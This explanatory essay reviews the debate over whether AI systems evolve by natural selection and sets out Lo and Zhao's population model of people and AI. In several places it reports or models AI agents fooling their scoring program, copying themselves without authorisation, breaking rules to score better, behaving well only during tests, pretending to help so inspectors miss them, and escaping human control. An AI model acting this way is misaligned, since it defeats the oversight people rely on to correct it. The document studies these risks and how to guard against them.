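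People also gave the agents their goals. An agent that only wants to pass a test may lose little by sacrificing itself once it believes it has failed. One that wanted to keep running, or to save resources for later, might be less willing to help its copies. But a more lasting shared goal could also make copies cooperate for longer, and these experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

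The agents also did not obtain the computing power for their own growth. More agents joined the message board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Unlike an ant colony, the group had not produced its own new members, and success at its project did not bring it more.

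Some of the agents' methods outlasted them. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the same message board and began signing their messages using the method the first group had invented.

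## The dispute over whether AI systems will evolve by natural selection

The later agents apparently learned the signing method from the message board, so it passed from one group to the next without anyone retraining the model. Passing on traits is one of the conditions for natural selection. Since 2023, AI researchers, biologists and philosophers have argued about whether AI systems meet the other conditions, and whether selection would then produce systems that harm people.

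### What natural selection requires

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the argument that most later writers answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Selection occurs when individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

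AI systems already loosely meet these conditions. Companies offer many models, and customers adapt them to different tasks. Even when a company trains a new model from scratch, it reuses designs, data and training environments, so the new model resembles the old one. People also copy successful systems more than unsuccessful ones.

Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was once so dominant that some websites required it, and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Users still left when it became slow and insecure, and rivals imitated Google's Chrome instead. Browsers met the conditions for natural selection, since they varied, inherited code and spread at different rates, but this did not make them hostile to their users. These conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them is little evidence of danger unless we also know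 what makes one variant spread faster than another.

Writers disagree about whether AI systems must also copy themselves to evolve by natural selection. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 commentary, holds that computers can't succeed people through evolution unless they replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. Hendrycks requires only that each version resemble the last, as ideas do when people imitate them. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) gives this weaker condition some support with a simulation in which selection occurs without reproduction. Selection can change AI systems even if people do all the copying, but the systems can't keep spreading against people's wishes unless they can copy themselves without human help.

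### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues from two main premises, that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He expects competition to lead to natural selection among AI systems. In his scenario, AI agents cost less than employees, so firms and armies give them more and more work. People check the results at first, but after months without a mistake, they save money by no longer checking. Managers then set broader goals and let the agents use bank accounts, direct other agents, and hire and fire staff. Firms and countries that hold back lose to rivals that don't. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people lose influence over the next generation's traits. A generation could take minutes, so selection could transform AI systems within a year.

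Hendrycks argues that selection would favour selfish agents because people will set different limits on them. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so he expects it to do better and spread. By the same reasoning, agents would gain from deceiving their overseers, acquiring power and avoiding shutdown. He also argues that the mechanisms that foster altruism among people, such as family ties and returned favours, might fail to make AI systems kind to people, and that less altruistic systems would outcompete any altruistic ones that developers build.

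Whether having more options makes an agent more successful depends on punishment. An agent gains by breaking the law only if the profit exceeds the fines and lost business. Where courts and customers hold firms responsible for what their agents do, a more restricted agent may earn more.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense because it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. An AI system that takes over a person's job and leaves them unemployed often counts too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts systems as selfish if they help develop AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. Under so broad a definition, saying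 that selfish AI will spread is close to saying that useful AI will spread. Firms may well buy systems that replace workers, but this wouldn't show that those systems will lie or resist shutdown.

### What happens if people do the selecting

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please, at least for a while. He also wanted it to reflect that people can offer AI systems contracts that reward good results, as they do with employees whose work they can't fully observe. If the systems did no useful work under these contracts, people might stop investing in them.

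Contracts help only if a system's goals depend on something that people can give or withhold. Cowen's point about pleasing people is stronger, but Hendrycks partly anticipated it by noting that a system can also spread by merely appearing useful.

A very simple model shows how much depends on this. Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

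Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a system's value for the trait, w is the number of successors it has, and w̄ is the average number of successors. Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors. The covariance term, Cov, gives the effect of selection, and the average term, E, gives the effect of anything that alters the trait as it passes to successors, such as retraining.

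Suppose half of all agents cut corners (z = 1) and half are careful (z = 0). Customers like quick results, so a corner-cutting agent has 1.2 successors for every one that a careful agent has. Selection alone raises the share of corner-cutters from 50% to 54.5%. If developers find a tenth of the corner-cutting successors and retrain them to be careful, the share falls to 49.1%. Over many generations, it settles at a level that depends on what share of these successors developers retrain.

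| Corner-cutting successors corrected in each generation | Long-run share of corner-cutters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% |

If cutting corners gives agents a 20% advantage, developers must correct at least one in six corner-cutting successors to eliminate the trait. If customers avoided agents that cut corners, the trait would decline without any correction, which is closer to what Cowen expects.

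Correction can also change which kind of misbehaviour spreads. Suppose developers catch 20% of the successors that cut corners openly, but only 5% of those that hide it by behaving well during tests. The open type dies out, while the hidden type grows to 70% of the population, although nobody wanted this result.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, centers its warning on a similar danger. Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide which systems to copy, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves and the environment determines which persist. One of their examples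 of an ecosystem is Tierra, where parasites appeared although nobody had selected for them.

They think some techniques are moving towards the ecosystem scenario, though they don't claim that today's AI has reached it. One such technique is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests whether the new version can do anything useful. Some changes improve the system's ability to write code, and so to make further changes.

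Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding will stay safe. Farmers have mostly selected for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways of escaping it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The hidden corner-cutters in the example spread for the same reason.

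Evolving AI could change much faster than organisms do, because it can inherit acquired traits. An animal's genes don't record what it learned, but a developer can build what one AI system learned into the next. *Instrumental succession* (2026) points out that language models already inherit from people in this way, since training builds common human patterns of language into them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* raises the possibility that an AI system could work out which ability it lacked, then find and add code that provides it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that learning and directed search can beat selection alone, but that if the measure of success is wrong, more search only brings the wrong behaviour sooner.

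The institute goes further in its summary, saying that an efficient self-copying system will eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Self-copying alone does not guarantee this. A system that ran short of chips might stop growing before it took much land or energy, unless it could also build chip factories.

To prevent an ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues propose controls on replication, oversight of model variants as a kind of genetic material, and incentives that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. According to the summary, central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Such control is hard to reconcile with models whose weights anyone can download. Governments could perhaps track every copy of a model that needs a large data centre, but they can't remove a small model from every private computer that holds it.

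### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this warning overstates how close we are to the ecosystem scenario. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, and Boudry restates their argument for general readers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Breeders can deliberately select for obedience and against aggression, whereas predators and diseases affect which animals breed without anyone aiming at a result. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no good reason to expect selfish AI while people do the selecting, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced without human supervision.

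In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this distinction to the Darwin Gödel Machine. He regards it as a breeding programme because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

Müller and colleagues objected that no single breeder is in charge. Users, hobbyists and competitors copy and alter open models. A company may select for obedience, but a platform can then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal can select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that they are all breeders too. Medieval farmers improved their crops without a central plan, and dog breeders with different aims produced many kinds of dog. Variety among breeders should therefore make it less likely that all AI evolves towards one selfish type.

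Boudry's reply is less reassuring about people who breed AI maliciously. A criminal could breed a system that copies itself and avoids removal, and one success might be enough to start an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice.

He also argues that greater intelligence doesn't make AI harder to control, because chess programs far surpass grandmasters and people control them as easily as before. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while agents that write code and use other computers have many more ways to interfere with people's control.

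If AI went feral, Boudry would expect an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. People drove several large animals extinct, but those animals had no technology, whereas people would have obedient AI systems to help them. However, parasites usually spare their hosts because they depend on them, and feral AI would depend on people only while people ran the computers and power stations it used.

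Feral AI might keep some of the traits it was trained to have. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Such inherited traits would help less if AI generations were very short, since selection would have more chances to remove them.

The meaning of "domesticated" is also disputed. In an article for Human Progress, a website about improvements in living conditions, Boudry treats control over reproduction as the mark of domestication, which makes house cats only partly domesticated. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject the assumption that domestic species are those under human control. National Geographic gives feral hogs and spreading blackberries as examples of domestic populations that people don't always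 control. Boudry's argument depends on who does the copying, so he could make it without the word. But calling an AI system domesticated because it suits human needs would not show that people control its reproduction.

### Failures that tests miss

The same journal published a condensed version of Boudry's answer, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, because nobody fully understands how these systems work inside. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

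In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is a risk but says it applied to all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a dog breeder's mistake affects only a few animals at first, and an AI company can release the same fault in millions of copies at once.

Müller and colleagues also warn that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use that leverage to gain further abilities, including self-replication. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing, which contains a lot of deception. A moth's wing markings, he says, are deceptive in the biological sense because fooling predators helps the moth's genes spread, whereas fooling someone does nothing for a language model's future copies.

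This last claim is doubtful. Developers use test results to decide how to train the next version, and customers keep paying for systems that seem to work. A system that fools either group can therefore have more influence on its successors, even if, like the moth, it doesn't want anything. Boudry is right that developers retrain systems when they notice deception, and this works against deception. But as with the hidden corner-cutters, the result depends on how much they notice.

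The two sides also disagree about what to do when the risk is uncertain. Müller and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the possible damage includes the collapse of human society, they think policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that this approach tends to leave out what people lose by doing without a technology. He argues that opposition to nuclear power, for example, caused tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he is open to a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

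### How to tell when AI has begun to evolve

To enforce such a ban, regulators would have to decide which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose examining the whole system, including its tools and memory, for a working cycle of evolution. They would ask whether it can start new copies, whether its prompts, memories, code or other traits persist, whether it can vary them, whether anything favours some variants over others, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers or robots.

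Each of these properties already exists in some form. Researchers have reported AI systems that copied themselves without authorisation. Coding agents rewrite their own code, companies reuse old models to build new ones, and customers and tests favour some versions over others. Published evidence does not yet show a population that keeps the whole cycle going for many generations while obtaining its own computing power and resisting removal.

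Current evidence therefore supports Hendrycks's three basic conditions and part of his account of competition, since firms are giving AI agents more and more work. The evidence for selfishness is weaker. Some agents have broken rules to do better in tests, but nobody has shown that rule-breaking models generally drive obedient ones out of the market. Such models could do so while people still controlled all the copying, if unnoticed misbehaviour raised their test scores and won customers. But people would have to lose control of copying before AI could compete with them as an independent population, or evolve resistance to one method of removal after another.

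Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's lineage, covering its prompts, memory, tools and any models merged to make it. Their proposed rules would forbid a system from obtaining cloud computing on its own or deploying itself without supervision. Each variant would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions and carry a signature that its developer could revoke.

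Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but these rules mostly forbid particular actions and don't measure how close a system is to spreading by itself. Epidemiologists measure how a disease spreads by the average number of new infections each infection causes. A suitable equivalent for AI would be the average number of lasting copies each copy makes. A small drop in the share of copies that defenders remove could turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Suppose each copy runs for a week and makes three more, and defenders remove 70% of the new ones before they can copy themselves. Each copy then leaves 0.9 successors on average, and the population shrinks. If defenders remove only 60%, each copy leaves 1.2, and 100 copies become about 3,800 in 20 weeks.

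### Fusion into one individual

Boudry and his critics both treat people and AI as separate populations. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) suggests that growing dependence could eventually join them into a single unit that natural selection acts on. It compares this with the origin of the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi. Long ago, one microbe came to live inside another, and its descendants became mitochondria, which provide most of the cell's usable energy. The two now reproduce together, so natural selection can act on the combined cell. Mitochondria that weaken their cell tend to leave fewer descendants because the cell itself leaves fewer.

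Mutual dependence alone does not create a new individual. Farmers and wheat depend on each other, but a farmer's children can grow a different variety or give up farming. Natural selection could act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs differed, passed on their particular combinations, and left different numbers of descendants because of those combinations.

Today, children inherit their genes from their parents but get their AI from companies, which supply much the same system to everyone. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey considers how parents could pass on both. Children's AI devices would start with the contents of their parents' devices. If a family's AI helped it raise more children, the family's genes and its version of the AI would both become more common.

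Commercial updates would work against this, because a company that replaces everyone's AI erases the differences between families' AIs. A human generation lasts about 30 years, so three centuries allow only ten rounds of joint inheritance, while companies can replace AI models every few months. The AI could therefore change many times for reasons unrelated to how many children its users had. For selection on the pairs to matter much, families would have to keep their own versions for generations.

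Fusion would also make each side dependent on the other. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes and can't live outside a cell, and human cells depend on mitochondria. In a human–AI individual, the AI might be unable to run or copy itself except as part of a family, and people might be unable to support themselves or raise children without it. This would not be coexistence in the sense used so far, because neither could persist and recover alone.

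The comparison with cells also leaves open whether people or AI would have more control. Most of the genes that mitochondria need are now in the cell's nucleus, so the host largely controls how they grow and multiply. People might be in the host's position at first, because they make the AI and decide how to use it. They could lose that position if the AI came to decide how people lived and when they had children.

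## A mathematical model of people and AI as two populations

In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler wrote that machines would probably "treat us kindly" because they need us as much as we need the lower animals. But people eat many of the animals they need, so being needed does not guarantee kind treatment. The argument also overlooks that when people prosper, they can build and run more machines of every kind, including those that did nothing to help. A machine that helps people therefore uses up resources that its rivals keep, while the rivals share the benefit.

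In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the MIT Sloan School of Management model people and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth. They work out when AI would benefit from helping people. The answer depends on accidents, because AI systems that share weights and data centres can all fail at once. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, then helping people improves a system's chance of being restored after such a failure.

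### Failure and repair

The model measures the AI population by computing power. One instance is the amount needed to run one copy of a reference AI model, so a larger AI model counts as several instances. A lineage consists of instances that inherit the same policy, such as a family of AI models. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts about three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

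In each generation, an instance is either self-directed, putting everything it earns into making more instances, or helpful, spending part of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health or the upkeep of infrastructure. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour "aligned", but the word describes only what the instance does, not its goals. Each instance inherits a probability of helping and acts independently of the others, so in a large lineage that probability is also the share of instances that help.

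Occasionally the whole lineage suffers a shock, such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then leave successors only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that a generation brings a shock |
| m | Successors that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation |
| c | Fraction of those successors that an instance gives up by helping |
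| s | Targeting accuracy: the chance that people restore a helpful instance. They restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances |
| h | Human repair capacity: the successors that people's help gives a restored instance after a shock |
| a | Self-repair capacity: the successors that every instance leaves after a shock without people's help |
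| B | Reward that people give in normal generations, as a fraction of m |
| f | Share of instances that help |

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage that falls to zero once never recovers, however fast it grew before. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. Without rewards, this is:

p × ln[(1 − s)h + a + f × r × h] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − f × c)]

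The first bracket is the average number of successors per instance after a shock, and the second is the number in a normal generation.

Suppose a shock comes in one generation out of 50 (p = 0.02), helping reduces an instance's growth by 10% (c = 0.10), m = 1.2, and h = 1. Suppose also that people always restore helpful instances and never restore the others, and that the AI can't repair itself.

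| Share that helps | 100 instances become, in a normal generation | 100 instances become, after a shock | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0 | Dies out |
| 5% | 119.4 | 5 | 12.1% |
| 20% | 117.6 | 20 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 114 | 50 | 12.1% |
| 100% | 108 | 100 | 7.8% |

A self-directed instance leaves an average of 1.18 successors across generations with and without shocks, compared with 1.08 for a helpful one. But a lineage of only self-directed instances dies out at the first shock, and a lineage of only helpful instances grows more slowly than it could in 49 generations out of 50. Mixed lineages grow faster than either, and they grow fastest when one instance in five is helpful.

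### The share that selection favours

At the best mixture, a little more helping gains as much after shocks as it loses in normal generations. Setting the gain equal to the loss and solving for f gives:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r

If the result is below zero, selection favours no helping, and if it is above one, every instance helps. The formula applies only when s is above one half. If people restore instances at random, helping puts an instance at a disadvantage and brings it no benefit in return.

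The first term, which Lo and Zhao call the hedge, is the value of helping as insurance. It rises when shocks are common and falls when helping takes a lot of resources. The second term, leakage, comes from people's mistakes, because a self-directed instance that people restore by accident gets the insurance without helping. The third, substitution, comes from self-repair, which replaces some of the protection that people would otherwise provide.

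| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a share of human repair capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A 10% error rate removes more than half of the helpful behaviour, and a small amount of self-repair removes most of the rest.

Helping disappears when f reaches zero. With no self-repair, this happens when 0.20 × (2s − 1) = 0.98 × (1 − s), so s = 1.18/1.38, or about 0.855. People who judge less accurately than that get no help, even from an AI population that can't survive a shock without them. With perfect accuracy, f reaches zero when 0.20 = 0.98 × a/h, so a/h is about 0.204. Once AI can do about a fifth as much repair as people can, helping disappears however accurately people judge. At an accuracy of 0.9, it disappears once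 AI can do only about 6% as much repair as people can.

Regular rewards in normal generations are a stronger incentive to help than the prospect of rescue from an accident that may never happen. People might give helpful instances extra data, hardware or capital. If r × B is at least as large as c, the reward makes up for what an instance loses by helping, and selection favours instances that always help. At an accuracy of 0.9, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Even a reward of 5% raises the helpful share from 0.08 to 0.21. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping a relative if the relative's benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the helper's loss.

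All these figures assume that instances of one lineage act independently, which is doubtful. In the orchard experiment, copies of Claude all decided to stop waiting for the apples to regrow. Lo and Zhao also model the opposite extreme, where every instance of a lineage takes the same action in a given generation. Such a lineage can't hedge by having only some instances help, so selection favours either full helping or none. With the same shock probability and cost, and no self-repair, selection favours full helping only if people are right more than 99.4% of the time. Even if people are always right, self-repair at 0.6% of human capacity is enough for selection to stop favouring full helping. The insurance argument is therefore much weaker for AI systems that behave alike.

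### How much help people need

Selection might keep some helpful behaviour in the AI population without keeping enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population in one human generation as:

g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

Here g is people's growth rate without AI. E is their exposure to AI, which is zero when there is no AI and rises with the number of AI instances per person. For each unit of exposure, b is how much helpful AI activity raises human growth, and d is how much self-directed AI activity lowers it.

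If exposure can rise without limit, people's own growth, g, eventually makes no difference, and they need a helpful share of at least d/(b + d). If exposure levels off at a maximum, E_max, their growth can offset part of the harm, and the required share falls to (d − g/E_max)/(b + d).

Suppose that exposure has no limit and that helpful activity does nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. People then need at least 10% of AI instances to be helpful. Setting f to 0.10 instead of zero in the two calculations raises the required accuracy from 0.855 to 0.915 and lowers the limit on self-repair from 0.204 to 0.102. At an accuracy of 0.9, which is between the old and new thresholds, selection would keep only up to 8% of instances helpful. The human population would therefore eventually decline towards zero if the AI population could outgrow it without repairs by people.

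If benefit and harm were equal, people would need half of all instances to help. Rescue after shocks could not produce that share here, because the hedge term is only 0.20 and the other terms can only reduce it.

### How the incentive can disappear

AI lineages might give up some growth to repair themselves. At an accuracy of 0.9, each unit of growth that an instance gives up by helping brings r × h/c = 8 units of extra repair from people. If a unit given up for self-repair produced less than 8 units of repair, selection would favour no self-repair. If it produced more, selection would favour self-repair and no helping. A gradual improvement in repair technology could therefore cause a sudden switch from helping to self-repair.

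Helping can also disappear without any new technology. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of repair after each shock, and a growing AI population has to share it. Human repair per instance, h, then falls, so self-repair becomes relatively more important. If self-repair starts at 1% of human capacity and accuracy is 0.9, selection at first favours a helpful share of about 0.065. This share falls to zero by the time the AI population is a little over six times as large. Lo and Zhao call this dilution and show that the loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human repair. If it can't, shocks keep shrinking the AI population and helping can return.

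Dilution applies best to resources that leave less for other instances when one uses them, such as replacement chips or a technician's time. A software patch can fix every copy at once, so the amount of repair per instance need not fall. Lo and Zhao make this second assumption elsewhere in the model. Which assumption is more accurate depends on whether future failures are mostly in software or hardware.

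People can lose the habit of rewarding helpful AI too. Finding out which systems have been helpful takes effort, and if those systems benefit everyone, a person can benefit without checking. The model divides people into those who check and those who restore instances at random. When both groups benefit equally, the number of checkers grows more slowly because only they spend effort on checking, and checking dies out.

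Even if every checker is always right, about 71% of people must check for overall accuracy to reach 0.855. Below that level, AI provides no help that could make checking worthwhile. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread once enough people do it but can still die out if too few do it at the start.

The model treats checking as an inherited trait, but human evolution is far too slow for this to be the main danger, and governments could tax everyone to pay for inspections. The same problem could arise much faster among companies, because a firm that pays for careful inspections may lose customers to a cheaper one that relies on other firms' inspections.

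### AI that cannot repair itself

Butler's conjecture is best supported when AI depends completely on people. If AI can't repair itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero in the model, even when too few instances help.

When people decline, they can repair less, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. With fewer AI instances per person, the harm to people also shrinks. Their growth rate, g, then outweighs the harm, which keeps their numbers from falling to zero. The proof assumes that exposure has an upper limit and that human repair capacity falls to zero as the human population does. In one simulation, selection kept 20% of instances helpful, but people needed 32%. People declined, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and AI grew again, somewhat like the cycles of hosts and parasites in Tierra.

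This protects people less than it seems to. In the model, a population can recover however small it becomes, but a real population of a few hundred can die out through inbreeding or bad luck, as the Neanderthal simulations showed. AI might also depend on only a small number of people. If 100,000 engineers and technicians could keep the data centres and chip factories running, AI would not need the other eight billion people.

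Even very little self-repair removes the protection. Suppose people no longer restore any instances, and a self-directed lineage loses 99.9% of its instances in each shock. If the lineage grows by 20% in each normal generation and a shock comes once every 50 generations, it grows about 7,600-fold between shocks. After a shock, it is still more than seven times as large as it was 50 generations earlier. AI could therefore be far worse at repair than people and still outlast them.

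### A race between helping and harm

When AI can repair itself and grow without people, the two populations can still reinforce each other's success or decline. A larger human population can do more repair, which makes helping people more valuable to AI lineages, and more help lets the human population grow. If the human population shrinks, it does less repair, so AI lineages gain less from helping and provide less help.

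Lo and Zhao simulated this with a shock probability of 0.10, a cost of 0.20, normal growth of 1.12, a targeting accuracy of 0.98 and a self-repair capacity of 0.5. People needed help from 32% of instances, and their repair capacity equalled their population in the model's units. With these values, selection favours enough help only when people can do almost six times as much repair as AI can do for itself.

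People started below that level. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held the AI population back while the human population grew. The share of helpful AI instances passed 32% in the fourth generation, and the human population then grew without limit. Another run started the same way but had only one shock in the first human generation. AI multiplied faster, its harm outweighed people's own growth before enough instances helped, and the human population shrank towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks, the helpful share passed 32% within ten human generations.

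Early AI failures helped people by slowing AI's growth while the human population was still growing. But the 52% figure applies only to these parameters and this starting point. It also depends on AI behaviour adjusting immediately to whatever share is best for AI growth, which could take many human generations.

### After human control ends

In the model so far, AI reproduces freely, and people influence it only through repairs and rewards. Today people can also refuse to deploy a system or cut off its computing power. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces an AI instance's growth when inspectors judge the instance to be self-directed.

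A harsher penalty does not always produce more help. In one example from the model, helping reduces an AI instance's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and copying itself beyond people's control reduces it by 20%. Inspectors are wrong in 10% of cases. Selection favours open self-direction if the penalty is below about 12%, and helping if it is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, selection favours pretending, because helpful instances are sometimes penalised by mistake, while successful pretenders never are. If inspectors were wrong in only 5% of cases, selection would still favour helping over pretending under the heaviest penalty. In this example, better inspections therefore do more to encourage helping than harsher penalties do.

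Control may produce real help that fades once people can no longer impose penalties, because helping still puts an instance at a disadvantage and one reason to help is gone. Suppose helping leaves an instance with 5% fewer successors in each generation, shocks are rare, and people no longer distinguish between helpful and self-directed instances. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed instances falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value.

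The decline can be much slower if people still restore helpful instances first. In three simulated cases of this kind, with 50 AI generations per human generation, the helpful share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended. It typically took another 12 to 45 human generations, or three centuries to more than a thousand years, to come close to its long-run level. In one case, that level was 0.20, below the 0.33 or so that people needed. Someone who studied only the first century would probably conclude that the AI was safe, just as an observer can mistake a slow decay of diversity for stable coexistence.

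People may also become less able to control AI as it becomes more reliable. Staying able to manage without AI slows people's growth and helps them only when AI fails. Suppose this independence reduces their growth by 30%, and AI goes through 50 generations in each human generation. If AI has a 1% chance of a serious failure in each of its generations, selection among people favours complete independence. If the chance is 0.2%, the favoured share drops to about 32%, which is below the 40% that people need to impose an effective penalty in Lo and Zhao's example.

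### How realistic the assumptions are

In the model's coexistence outcome, people and AI both increase without limit. Neither population has a carrying capacity, so they never run short of land or energy. Competition for these resources can enter only through d, which, unlike the effect of crowding in the Lotka–Volterra equations, stays the same as the populations grow. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether people could still afford land and energy in an economy full of machines, which was Moravec's main worry.

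The benefit and harm terms also measure only population growth. If AI made people richer and they chose to have fewer children, this would count as harm in the model. The model also assumes that the human population would grow without AI, although many countries already have too few births to maintain their populations. If g were negative, people would need more helpful AI just to keep their numbers steady.

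Another weak point is what counts as a shock. AI companies can store copies of a model's weights in several places, so a failure that eliminates every instance except those that someone restores may be extremely rare. Rarer shocks would make helping less valuable, since the hedge term is p/c. The company that owns a failed model usually decides whether to restore it, and it has reason to restore a profitable model even if that model harms people who are not its customers. Targeting accuracy therefore depends partly on how closely a model's profit matches its benefit to the public.

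The model does not require AI to plan. A system that expected a failure might help people in order to earn their support, without waiting for selection to favour this over many generations. But it might also hide its self-directed behaviour, or build its own means of repair before anyone noticed. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had already spent days trying to fool the program that scored them. Lo and Zhao accept that more capable systems might adapt on purpose or influence the institutions that judge them, but they leave such strategies out of the model.

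Nobody has measured the model's parameters, and Lo and Zhao say they have no record of past events from which to estimate the chance of a shock. To see how much the results depend on the numbers, they drew 400,000 random combinations from illustrative ranges, with no self-repair and no rewards. Selection favoured enough help for people in only 2.4% of the combinations. This rose to 99.7% when they used more favourable ranges for shocks, accuracy, cost and the required share together. With the original ranges and a reward worth 20% of normal growth, it was 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not estimates of people's chances of survival.

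Lo and Zhao also report that they used language models to check and extend their mathematical model and to derive several of its results, which they then reviewed. The formula for the helpful share is simple enough to check by hand, but the longer proofs about the two populations need more careful checking by others.

### Other models from ecology

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from mutualism, in which each of two populations helps the other grow. The model links people and AI through physical, psychological and social effects. It includes the benefits each side supplies to the other, the damage from conflict, and governance, the rules and institutions that limit both. Chakraborty derives conditions under which the system has a single balance point and moves toward it from any starting point. If those conditions held in reality, both sides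 would recover from setbacks. Lo and Zhao cannot guarantee such recovery when AI can grow alone.

In Chakraborty's simulations, mutualism under governance led to stable coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could let one side dominate, trap both in a relationship with few benefits, or hold back development. This resembles the finding that penalties on AI can be too weak or too strong. But Chakraborty puts governance into the equations as a stabilising force, so the model gives little independent evidence that real institutions would have that effect. The model is also mainly about where the system settles, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether lineages that help people would lose out to lineages that don't.

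Mutualism would matter less to AI populations that could take over computers by hacking into them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models such populations and finds that, if the agents collaborate, their number grows rapidly once it passes a threshold.

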